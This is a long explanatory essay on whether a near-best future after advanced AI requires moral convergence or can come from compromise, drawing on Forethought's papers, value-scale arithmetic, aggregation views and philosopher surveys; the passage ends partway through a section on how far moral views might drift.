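# Whether a near-best future needs moral convergence or can come from compromise

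## What the question is and how the value of a future is measured

A near-best future is one in which humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI and ends up with nearly as good a civilisation as it could have had. Philosophers who study the long-term future disagree about how humanity could achieve this. One possibility is moral convergence, in which most people come to hold the correct values and act on them. The other is compromise, in which people still disagree but trade and bargain so that each group, including whichever is right, gets most of what it cares about.

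Two imagined worlds show the difference. In the shared-values world, people reflect for a long time with help from AI systems, and nearly everyone arrives at the correct view of what makes a future good. They then use the resources they can reach accordingly. In the divided world, people never agree. Most want a happy, free and peaceful civilisation of a fairly familiar kind, while a minority are total utilitarians, who hold that the best world is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. The two groups make a deal in which the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy that ships can reach. This deal comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought. The paper is the fullest treatment of the question so far.

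The divided world may come very close to the best future, although the shared-values world is the more obvious candidate. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion equally useful galaxies are within reach. By giving up one of them, the utilitarians lose, by their own reckoning, about a billionth of what they could have had. The majority gets the one well-run galaxy it wanted. The future is then close to the best whichever group is right about ethics, and nobody has had to change their mind. It is much less clear how often real disagreements could be resolved this way, and saying anything useful about that first requires a way to measure how close a future is to the best.

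### Measuring a future by a gamble

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly co-written with Moorhouse, uses a scale on which extinction has value 0 and a best feasible future has value 1. A best feasible future is one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go. If someone far better informed than anyone alive today drew ten thousand possible futures at random, with likelier ones drawn more often, a best feasible future would be about as good as the best of them. It is what humanity gets if things go exceptionally well, though it is still some way short of perfection.

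Every other future gets its number from a comparison. On one side is the future in question, call it F, for certain. On the other is a gamble that gives the best feasible future (B) with probability p, and extinction (E) the rest of the time. If p is close to 1, the gamble is better than F. If p is close to 0, F is better. Somewhere in between the two are exactly as good as each other, and the p at that point is the value of F:

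v(F) = p, where F is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of B and chance 1 − p of E.

The scale is consistent because the expected value of the gamble is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A near-best future, or eutopia, is worth more than 0.9 on this scale, and a mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so going from 0.45 to 0.55 is as large a gain as going from 0.1 to 0.2.

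Some futures are worse than extinction, so no value of p works for them. We can still measure such a future by finding the odds at which a gamble between it and the best future is exactly as good as extinction. If those odds are even, the terrible future has value −1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future that sounds close to ideal, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, and they can choose to live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering anyone. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

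The value of common-sense utopia can be measured by comparing it with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. Many people would prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Suppose someone still prefers the guarantee when the chance of the best future rises to 90%, and finds the two options equally good only at 95%. For that person, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.95 and is already near-best. A total utilitarian may value it very differently. If the best feasible future would hold a billion times as much wellbeing, common-sense utopia has a value of one billionth, and even a one-in-a-million chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is a thousand times better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

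The same future can score 0.95 on one moral view and close to zero on another, even when all the facts about it are agreed. A moral view is "easygoing" if a wide range of futures count as mostly great on it, and "fussy" if only a narrow range do. "Near-best" is therefore always short for "near-best on some moral view", and the convergence-or-compromise question is about the score on the correct view.

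The scale relies on four conditions from standard expected utility theory, and not everyone accepts them. Any two prospects must be comparable, and the ranking must not be circular. No outcome may be so good or so bad that no probability could offset it. And mixing two options with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order. Comparability is the hardest condition to accept, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is a very substantive assumption. Somebody who thinks a civilisation of contemplatives and a civilisation of explorers cannot be ranked against each other may be unable to give a value for p. Others reject the idea that a future can be good from an impartial standpoint. But the scale does not presuppose consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on its results, since people who believe in duties and rights can still rank outcomes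 as better or worse.

Talk of gambling on extinction can sound like advice to gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish hoping from choosing, since someone can think a gamble is the better prospect and also think it would be very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies dream of a universe of blissful AIs and might put humanity's survival at risk to get it. The distinction between hoping and choosing answers this worry for people who accept moral limits on what they may do to others. But it wouldn't stop a strict maximiser, who thinks the better prospect is always the one to choose.

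In this argument, "extinction" means that humans die out and no morally valuable successor replaces them. That outcome is the zero point on the scale. The score of a universe with happy AIs and no humans would therefore depend on whether such beings have value under the correct moral view.

Low numbers can also mislead by making a future sound worse than it is. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse worried that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren. Such a future need not be barren, since its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything good that has happened so far. The number only measures how the future's value compares with that of the best possible one.

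### What "correct" means, and what it takes to aim at the good

All of this depends on the phrase "the correct moral view", and many people doubt that there is one. Moral realism, as MacAskill uses the term, is the view that there are objective facts about value, true whatever anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this, but they can still care how the future goes and fear that it will go badly, so MacAskill suggests they read "the correct moral view" as "what I would endorse after ideal reflection".

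The question still makes sense under the translation, but its meaning changes slightly. For a realist, there is one standard, and the future either comes close to it or doesn't. For an anti-realist, the standard depends on who is asking, so two people whose views would differ after reflection can both be right when they score the same future differently. Forethought suggests that readers who find both labels unclear can instead predict whether humans, aliens and AIs would all reach the same ethical views under good conditions for reflection, or whether only those who started with similar views would agree. Readers can also ask whether they would endorse the resulting views.

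A second distinction concerns motives. Philosophers distinguish wanting the good *de dicto* (roughly, "of what is said") from wanting it *de re* ("of the thing itself"). Forethought gives the example of Alice, who wants to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. Suppose she learns that something else would be better. If she carries on as before, she was motivated by the good *de re*, because she wanted to help the poor, a good thing, for its own sake. If she changes course, she was motivated at least partly by the good *de dicto*, because she wanted to do what was best, whatever that turned out to be.

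Both Alices may be admirable, and in ordinary life it can be hard to tell them apart. The difference between them matters when the best futures are rare and strange. People devoted to a particular cause will then reach such a future only if their cause happens to lead there, whereas people who want the good de dicto have a reason to find out what such a future would be and to work towards it.

### Three routes to a narrow target

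If most possible futures were near-best, nobody would need to aim for one. The question is more interesting if few are, though that alone doesn't make a near-best future unlikely. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers tried to build them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small and distant island. The ship may get there because everyone aboard steers for it. They call the moral equivalent widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or WAM-convergence, meaning that most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and are moved to act on it. Each adjective matters, since a civilisation could agree completely on a mistaken view, or know what would be best and not care much. If WAM-convergence would happen under good conditions, it might not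 matter how many people are in charge. Forethought reports that a surprising number of early readers thought a lone world dictator, given good conditions, would have a fair chance of working out what is best and bringing it about.

Partial convergence followed by bargaining may also lead to a near-best future. In this case, only a minority, weighted by power, comes to hold the correct moral view and act on it, and these people bargain with everyone else for what they need. Forethought puts the lower limit for this minority at something like one person in a million. Dictatorship is far more dangerous on this route, because it can leave people with the right values nothing to bargain with.

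A near-best future might also come about without anyone aiming for it. People who pursue their own interests, or some ideology of their own, might produce one as a by-product, just as wings evolved more than once without any creature intending to fly. For this to be more than luck, something has to connect what people want to what is good.

People with the correct values could also get what they want by force. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave this possibility out because they see no reason why such people would be more likely than others to win a fight.

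A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* proposed an alternative to the island metaphor, in which society is a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. The reader asked whether it would be wiser to improve the ship than to steer for a destination it will probably miss. The reader accepted that near-best futures are rare, so the disagreement is over how to respond. Even that disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because MacAskill says that people today have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and in the near term he wants a society able to guide itself towards them, which is similar to improving the ship.

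### Where the question came from

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out an early and influential version of the hope for convergence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was asking what goal to give a superintelligent AI, and he didn't trust its programmers, or anyone else, to write down the right moral principles. He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act on the result "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". For example, if a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in the sense that matters he wants box B.

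Yudkowsky allowed for the possibility that people would disagree. If their extrapolated wishes diverged, the AI was to leave options open, and if those wishes proved too chaotic to work with, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely. A simple majority was not enough, since a strong and settled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one among 60%. He called the essay obsolete within days of writing it, but people continued to discuss the idea. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry in the reference wiki of an online forum, lists the possibility that human values do not converge among the idea's main problems.

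Nine years later, Paul Christiano (2013) framed the question differently in *Why might the future be good?*, describing two stories he kept hearing. In one, self-interested people bargain with each other and so create a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people with altruistic values use their influence to make the world good. Christiano thought that deliberate altruism mattered far more, and that altruists would be responsible for most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources.

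Most of the value that exists in a future can be a small part of the value that was possible. Christiano counts a world with twice as many happy people as twice as good. On such a view, altruists with 1% of the resources could supply nearly everything worthwhile in a future that scores little more than 0.01. He was more hopeful about a successful bargain among all of humanity's long-term values. By his own standards, he expected the result to be perhaps ten times worse than a future shaped by his values alone, and probably not a thousand times worse. He called that "only modestly" worse. If a future shaped by his values would score 1, the bargained one would score about 0.1, well short of mostly great.

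In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) then explained how people with conflicting values can both gain by trading. In his main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each thinks the deal makes the world better. But Ord measured the gains by the traders' own moral views, and for most of the paper he set aside whether a trade might be bad on the correct moral view, if there is one.

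In August 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought took up that missing comparison, asking how much value, on the correct moral view, would remain after people with different values had traded with each other. They doubted that most people would ever converge on the right values. They thought compromise was a likelier way to reach a mostly-great future, provided that power stays spread out and nobody gets their way by threatening to do what others most abhor.

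## How narrow the target is on different moral views

The need for convergence or compromise rests on the premise that a near-best future is unlikely unless someone aims for it. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the companion essay to *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill defend this premise by first arguing that a single mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They then sort moral views by how they relate resources to value, and find very few on which a wide range of futures would be near-best.

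They also give a test for fussiness. A moral view is fussy if, on that view, fewer than about 1% of the futures in which humanity survives, weighted by likelihood, are mostly great. The test assumes that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome de dicto (whatever outcome is in fact best), so that it measures only the size of the target.

### How one mistake can cost most of the value

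On nearly every moral view, the present world has an enormous flaw. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and Forethought thinks their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Most religions hold that most people follow the wrong faith or none. These views contradict one another, but on each of them the world has lost much of the value it could have had, and many people haven't noticed.

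Wealth mostly fixes problems that people want to fix but can't afford to. It does much less to correct mistakes that leave everybody content, so the abundance and freedom of a common-sense utopia may not be enough for a great future, though many people would say they are.

Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, gives an example. Suppose a civilisation can support either one trillion people with a wellbeing of 10 each, or a hundred trillion with a wellbeing of 1. The larger population is ten times better on the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, and subtracts value if it is below. Each life counts for the difference. With a threshold of 2, the smaller population is worth 8 trillion and the larger one minus 100 trillion. Everyone in either world may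 be glad to be alive, so nobody would complain and alert the civilisation to its error.

The treatment of digital minds is just as risky. If people own these minds and use them like any other software, the minds may be far worse off than they could have been, and they may vastly outnumber everyone else. Giving them full rights could also go wrong, because a fast-growing digital population would soon hold most of the votes. On a view that gives special importance to human values, nearly everything worthwhile might then disappear. Forethought also lists possible mistakes about the nature of wellbeing, the division of space, and the weighing of happiness against suffering. On most of these issues, no choice is safe on every reasonable view.

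Forethought's simple model of this treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A single low factor is enough to make the product low. For example, factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

With five factors, the average future has a value of (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th centile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th centile has a value of 0.48. A best feasible future is defined as one at the 99.99th centile, which is about 0.64 in this model. If we rescale values so that 0.64 becomes 1, the average future is worth about 0.05. Roughly one future in 160 is mostly great, and one in 3,800 is near-best.

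That puts the five-factor model just under the 1% line for fussiness. With four factors, about 1.5% of futures are mostly great, which is just over the line. So the model supports the claim that great futures are uncommon, but how uncommon depends on the number of separate ways to go wrong, which nobody knows.

The assumption that the factors are independent matters even more. Moorhouse (who posts as finm) noted in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* by MacAskill and finm (2025), a forum summary of the essay, that correlation between the factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any factor on average. If all five were perfectly correlated, the average future would be worth about 0.17 instead of 0.03, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Some correlation seems likely, since a civilisation that reasons carefully about population ethics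 will probably also reason carefully about digital minds. The researcher Carl Shulman also objected that fixing one factor in so fragile a world still leaves the others wrong, but this affects what to work on, not how narrow the target is.

Another complaint is that no factor in the model can fall below zero, so the model can't represent a future that is worse than nothing. But a civilisation could carry suffering wildlife to other planets or mistreat digital minds on a vast scale. Moorhouse accepts in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series doesn't discuss negative futures. He says he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore.

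The model would make more sense if only one factor could be negative, because two terrible mistakes would otherwise multiply into something good. That factor would determine whether the future is good or bad, and the others would determine how much of it there is. Success on the other factors would then make a bad future worse. For example, filling the galaxies with miserable minds does more harm than filling one planet with them. Adding negative futures therefore lowers the expected value of the future, possibly below zero, and does not widen the target.

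### Linear views and the best use of a galaxy

The argument from mistakes relies on a list, and each item is open to dispute. The classification of views is more systematic and starts from the question of how the greatest achievable value grows as a civilisation gains resources.

On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. Each region of space adds value regardless of what happens elsewhere. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, unless something else put the other galaxies to excellent use.

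A civilisation has to use the galaxies well, not just reach them. On a linear view, its score is roughly the share of resources it uses multiplied by how efficiently it turns them into value, relative to the best possible use. A civilisation that settles 80% of the galaxies and uses them at 60% of the best possible efficiency scores 0.48, just short of mostly great. One that settles every galaxy but uses them at 5% efficiency scores 0.05.

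Forethought expects typical efficiency to be low because it thinks value per unit of resources follows a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases are far larger than the rest. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all follow this pattern, and the intensity of experiences may too. When Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense, over half said the top one was at least twice as intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. Human brains are very alike, and designed minds could differ far more. The best use of matter might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, and almost every other use might be far less valuable.

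People's memories of their own best moments are weak evidence about how much value a galaxy could produce. Forethought partly answers this by arguing that anyone unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail should average over the possibilities, and that the average will itself have a fat tail. But the conclusion depends heavily on the fat tail. If ordinary flourishing societies were 70% as efficient at producing value as the best possible ones, a linear view would require wide settlement of space and little else, and many expanding civilisations might qualify as near-best.

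Forethought considers why even a total utilitarian might value each extra galaxy less than the last. Perhaps the best use of resources is to look for a way to create infinite value, or to trade with civilisations elsewhere that control far more resources. The most promising attempts would come first, so later resources would add less. A civilisation might then need fewer resources, but it would still have to pursue a very unusual goal, and few would do so by accident.

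### What a ceiling on value changes

Linear views also imply that a tiny chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people can't accept this, and it is an example of what philosophers call fanaticism. One way to avoid fanaticism is to adopt a bounded view, on which value has a ceiling. Once a future is close to the ceiling, making it a billion times larger adds very little value.

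How easy a bounded view is to satisfy depends largely on what the upper limit applies to. The most natural choice is the value of the whole universe. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part anyone can observe, and it probably contains a great many other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, so if the value function is smooth, it is almost linear over the range humanity can affect.

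Suppose other civilisations hold a billion times as much value as humanity could add, and have already brought the universe halfway to its maximum value. If value follows the curve x/(x + 1), the second half of humanity's contribution is worth less than the first half by under one part in a billion. Someone who thinks value follows this curve should therefore want nearly the same things from humanity's future as someone who thinks value is linear.

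Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a more general result. They study views on which the value of a world is not simply the sum of what each being contributes. When a large enough population exists that our choices can't affect, many of these views come to agree with some additive view. Average utilitarianism, on which the best world has the highest average wellbeing, shows how this works. Start with N background people whose average wellbeing is a, and add n people whose wellbeing sums to W. The average changes by

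(Na + W)/(N + n) − a = (W − na)/(N + n).

If N is vastly larger than n, our actions hardly change the denominator. The value of what we do then depends on W − na, the total wellbeing of the new people minus a for each of them. This is a critical-level view, which is additive.

The result depends on a large background population. If humanity were alone in a small universe, a ceiling on the universe's value would affect humanity's choices much more. Someone who wants an easygoing view whatever the cosmology has to apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes and ignore value elsewhere. The ceiling must also be low enough for a civilisation to get near it, or the view will be almost linear again.

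Views of this "difference-making" type can rank option A above option B even when B gives the universe at least as good a chance as A of reaching any given level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some levels. This is odd, because the world as a whole can only expect to do worse under A. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a serious problem, but they still ask whether the views would be easygoing if someone accepted it.

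### Counting goods and bads together or apart

The answer depends on how the view combines good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. MacAskill and finm write g for the amount of goods and b for the amount of bads, and distinguish two formulas:

- Separate aggregation: v = f(g) + h(b). The goods go through one curve and the bads through another, and the view adds the results, with h(b) negative.
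- Joint aggregation: v = f(g − b). The view subtracts the bads from the goods first, and only the remainder goes through the curve.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a mixed future, with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads, to a pure future, with 5 units of goods and no bads. Suppose, for illustration, that x units of goods are worth f(x) = x/(x + 1), which has a ceiling of 1, and that bads count equally in the other direction. Joint aggregation applies f to goods minus bads, so the mixed future is worth f(9) = 0.90 and the pure one f(5) = 0.83, which makes the mixed future better. Separate aggregation applies f to goods and bads separately, so the mixed future is worth f(10) − f(1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the pure one 0.83. The pure future is now better because the one unit of bads subtracts 0.50, while the five extra units of goods add only 0.08.

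The ranking depends on the curve. With x/(x + 10), which flattens more slowly, separate aggregation gives the mixed future 0.41 and the pure one 0.33, so the mixed future ranks higher there too. Separate aggregation penalizes bads severely when the ceiling is low enough for a modest amount of goods to get close to it, but an easygoing view needs a ceiling that low.

The target becomes extremely narrow in a large civilisation. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around a single star already achieves half of the greatest possible value, and that a civilisation around all 10²² reachable stars devotes just one star's worth of its resources to bads. That is one part in 10²², the same proportion as four millionths of a cent out of world wealth of about $400 trillion. If bads weigh as much as goods, they take away at least half of the greatest possible value, so the future fails to be mostly great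 even though its goods almost reach that maximum. A perfect society around one star, with no bads, would do about as well.

Many people also think the worst futures are worse than the best futures are good. If so, an even smaller amount of bads would be enough to keep a future from being near-best. Therefore, if goods and bads are aggregated separately, it is easy to produce enough good but almost impossible to avoid producing too much bad.

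A forum commenter, OscarD, objected that separate aggregation is implausible from the start because it is unclear whether the units should be moments, whole lives or even galaxies. If the units are moments, every headache in an otherwise happy life counts as a bad, and no large civilisation could keep the number of bads low enough. If they are whole lives, a civilisation might succeed by ensuring that every life is worth living overall.

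Joint aggregation avoids this extreme sensitivity. A civilisation around 10²² stars could devote 40% of its resources to bads and still have a huge surplus of goods, so it would come very close to the ceiling. Forethought accepts that this view is easygoing, but the view has a problem that Forethought calls "scale-tipping". A future with a million galaxies of bads, and just enough galaxies of goods to cancel them out, has a total value of zero, so it is no better or worse than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star creates a surplus of one star's worth of goods, which makes the whole future mostly great, although hardly anything in it has changed.

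Very bad futures raise a further problem for easygoing views. If value has a lower limit as well as an upper one, a world near the lower limit can hardly get worse. On a joint view, it could then be worth accepting an even chance of adding any amount of suffering for an even chance of adding enough goods to make up for the suffering that already exists. If there is no lower limit, the worst future may be, say, 10,000 times as bad as the best future is good. A one-in-10,000 chance of the worst then cancels out a near-certainty of the best, and early extinction may look like the better prospect. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that easygoing views form a narrow and unattractive group. Their argument shows that these views have very unappealing implications, as every other view considered here does, but it does not show that easygoing views are false.

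### Attempts to build a better easygoing view

OscarD suggested a view that would keep the ceiling and avoid scale-tipping. A world's value would be its people's average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. In the scale-tipping case, the average is barely above zero after someone adds the utopia, so the value is too.

MacAskill replied that this is a version of the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's "variable-value" view that treats negative worlds linearly. He agreed that it avoids scale-tipping, but said that it still has to be a difference-making view, or it will be linear in practice, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good. It also violates separability, the principle that people whom a choice doesn't affect should make no difference to which option is better. OscarD accepted these points and said they were part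 of why he favoured the total view.

The proposal also might not be easygoing. It limits how much value population size can add, but it doesn't limit average wellbeing, so the fat-tail problem returns for the quality of lives. If designed minds could be a hundred times happier than the people in common-sense utopia, that utopia would score at most about 0.01 against a future full of such minds.

MacAskill has since developed another bounded view with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) starts from the idea that a world of many different excellent lives is better than a world of the same size that repeats one excellent life. On this view, each experience adds value to a small area on a map of all possible kinds of experience, and near-copies add less and less. In a toy version of the map with nine cells, repeating one kind of life can never bring the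 total value above 6, whereas a varied world can approach 9.

This gives a reason for value to have a ceiling, since there are only so many different forms of life or experience to create, but it doesn't obviously make the target wider. MacAskill thinks that getting close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of these forms, and common-sense utopia would probably fall far short of that. A universe full of copies of the most efficient mind would also do badly on this view, though it could be close to ideal on a linear view. The new view therefore adds another way for moral theories to disagree about whether a future is nearly perfect.

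The saturation view also has trouble with suffering. Commenting on MacAskill's (2026) forum summary of *The Saturation View*, Tobias Häberli objected that, on this view, one more person's torture would count for almost nothing if enough similar torture had already happened, though it would be no less terrible for the victim. The value of what people do here could also depend on the experiences of distant aliens, which nobody can check. MacAskill regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the view.

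### Comparing value across rival theories

The classification assumes that any two prospects can be compared. Forethought notes that some views with gaps in their rankings still allow numerical measurement, as Erik Carlson has shown, but larger gaps would blur the line between fussy and easygoing views. Suppose the contemplatives and the explorers each have the best civilisation of its kind, and the two civilisations can't be ranked against each other. Neither is worse than the other, but that doesn't make them equally good, and if one has a value of 1, the other may have no numerical value. Many futures might then be "not worse than the best" without being near-best in the defined sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave this for later work, and it may be the least explored way of avoiding their conclusion.

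People who are unsure which view is correct face a further difficulty. Forethought imagines someone who gives equal credence to three views, with the following illustrative values:

| Future | Linear view | Ceiling but no floor | Ceiling and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

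The simple average for common-sense utopia is 0.53, so it counts as mostly great. Averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views. The views don't require this, because 0 and 1 were chosen only as a convenient way to write each one down. MacAskill calls comparing theories like this "a big mistake".

Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If we always give the best feasible future a value of 1, this discovery cut the weight that the linear view gives to any fixed good, such as saving one life, to less than a billionth of what it had been. It seems absurd that a view that values size should lose nearly all its influence because the universe is larger than we thought.

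Forethought suggests comparing the views in pairs. Bads count in the same way on the linear view and the view with no floor, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. That means multiplying every number in the linear column by 10,000. Reaching the ceiling is equally good on the two bounded views, so their numbers stay as they are. The average value of the best future is now about 3,334, and the average for common-sense utopia is about 0.87. Common-sense utopia has fallen from 0.53 of the best to less than 0.0003, only because the linear view was rescaled.

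The change can also reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious plan offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan offers a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. On the simple average, the cautious plan is worth 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. On the pairwise scale, the cautious plan is worth about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Forethought also tried a statistical method that gives each theory the same spread of values across possible outcomes, which put the cautious plan slightly ahead.

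On both the pairwise and the statistical method, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones. Someone torn between these views should then mostly judge good futures as a linear view would, and so should be fussy about which futures count as great. Forethought mentions a possible way to avoid this conclusion. Before learning anything about the universe, a person with a linear view would want most of their influence to fall in the worlds where the most value is possible, perhaps an infinite amount. If influence could be traded between theories in this way, nearly all of the linear view's influence might fall in other possible worlds, and the more easygoing views would determine what counts as a great future in this one.

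## What present agreement and past moral progress show about convergence

If near-best futures are rare on most moral views, humanity will probably reach one only by aiming for it, and the simplest way to do that is for nearly everyone to aim for it together. This is called WAM-convergence, short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It requires people to want the good de dicto, meaning whatever the good turns out to be, and not just some particular cause. Forethought asks whether this convergence would happen under "reasonably good conditions", in which there are no other obstacles, such as an early decision that later generations can't undo.

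Each part of WAM-convergence can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with a kind of mind that nobody has yet imagined. In one civilisation, one person in a thousand works this out and is eager to act on it, but nobody else is interested, so the view is accurate and motivating but not widespread. In a second, everybody agrees that the galaxies should hold copies of Earth and works hard to create them, so the agreement is widespread and motivating but inaccurate. In a third, everybody learns the truth but lacks the motivation to act on it and uses the galaxies for private pleasures instead, much as people today may believe that they ought to give more to charity and still not do it.

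Most of the evidence for optimism about convergence concerns only whether people agree. A poll can show that they agree but not that they are right, and it gives little evidence of what they would give up for their beliefs.

### Agreement on things that are useful for almost anything

Optimists can point out that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. Many disagreements that seem moral are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different consequences. Once people correct their factual mistakes, they might find that they already shared the same values.

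Forethought replies that people agree on these goods largely because the goods are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists think wellbeing is pleasure, and others think it is getting what one wants. Both want to cure diseases, because a healthy person usually enjoys life more and can do more of what they want, though neither view counts health as good in itself.

This agreement could break down when technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might become uniform bliss, with hardly any preferences left. Someone who cares about satisfying preferences may then think that each further change that increases pleasure makes the life worse.

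Professional philosophers already disagree about these ultimate goals. In late 2020, 1,785 of them answered a survey about their views. Among those who answered the question on wellbeing, 53% favoured an "objective list", on which some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, while 19% favoured the satisfaction of desires and 13% favoured pleasure or other experiences. They split about evenly on ethical theory, with 37% favouring virtue ethics, 32% duty-based theories and 31% consequentialism (some chose more than one).

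Philosophers agree much more about practical questions than about ethical theory. In a separate survey of 364 philosophers, most of them ethicists, 91% of those with an opinion thought that abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. Among those who work on punishment, 85% thought that capital punishment should be illegal. Yet the same group was split almost evenly over ethical theory. We would expect this pattern if people with different ultimate values can often support the same present-day policies. Shared politics may also explain some of the agreement, since liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one.

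These philosophers know many of the same arguments, and some have thought about them for decades, so a little more reading probably won't make them agree. Among those who answered the same questions in 2009 and 2020, the balance of opinion on most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. Still, fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited in 2020 completed the questionnaire. Future people could also do far more reflection than fits in a single career.

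Agreement on nearly everything may also not be enough to reach a near-best future. Forethought imagines two groups that each list the improvements they want in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty. Much further down, when the world may be very unlike ours, the lists no longer overlap, and pursuing a near-best future on one group's view rules out a near-best future on the other's.

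The model from the previous section multiplies five factors together, so disagreement about just one can greatly reduce how much one group values another's ideal future. Suppose two groups agree completely on four factors, but each gives the other's preferred choice on the fifth a score of 0.1. Even if the other four factors are perfect, each group will think the other's ideal future is worth only a tenth of the best.

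### Agreement under pressure

People also agree because disagreeing can harm them. Someone with very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. A group whose views differ sharply from those of a powerful neighbour risks coercion or even war.

Forethought's main example is the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy in the 19th century and regarded it as a defining part of its religion. The US federal government put intense pressure on the Church to end the practice. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation that the Church should prohibit polygamy, and it did. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

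Today's Mormons sincerely reject polygamy, which their ancestors thought God had endorsed, and nobody had to refute the old view before people adopted the new one. A pollster who found that Mormons and other Americans agreed about polygamy, but didn't know this history, might easily conclude that both groups had reasoned their way to the same answer.

Forethought also notes that many countries abolished slavery and the slave trade because Britain pressed them to, that conquerors have often spread their religions, and that Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. Pressure can therefore spread good values, and the results can last long after the pressure has gone. But because pressure spreads the values of whoever is powerful, agreement produced this way is evidence of moral accuracy only if people with better values also tend to have more power.

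### How far views might drift

People may also agree because they haven't yet thought hard. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a forum summary of their essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together, whichever way each goes. If they walk 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

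Forethought's diagram of this idea treats reflection as at least partly a random walk through a space of possible views. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest modelling the walks as independent, in which case the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. To see why, suppose each view moves one unit in a random direction at every step. Many of the steps partly cancel, and after t steps the average squared distance from the start is t. The gap between two views depends on both sets of steps, so its average square is 2t. The typical distances are therefore:

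- from the starting point: √t
- between two views: √(2t)

Random wandering separates people much more slowly than the comparison with walkers suggests. If two people are one metre apart after walking 10 metres and each continues in a straight line, they will be about 16 kilometres apart after 100 miles. If they wander at random instead, the typical gap will be only about 127 metres.

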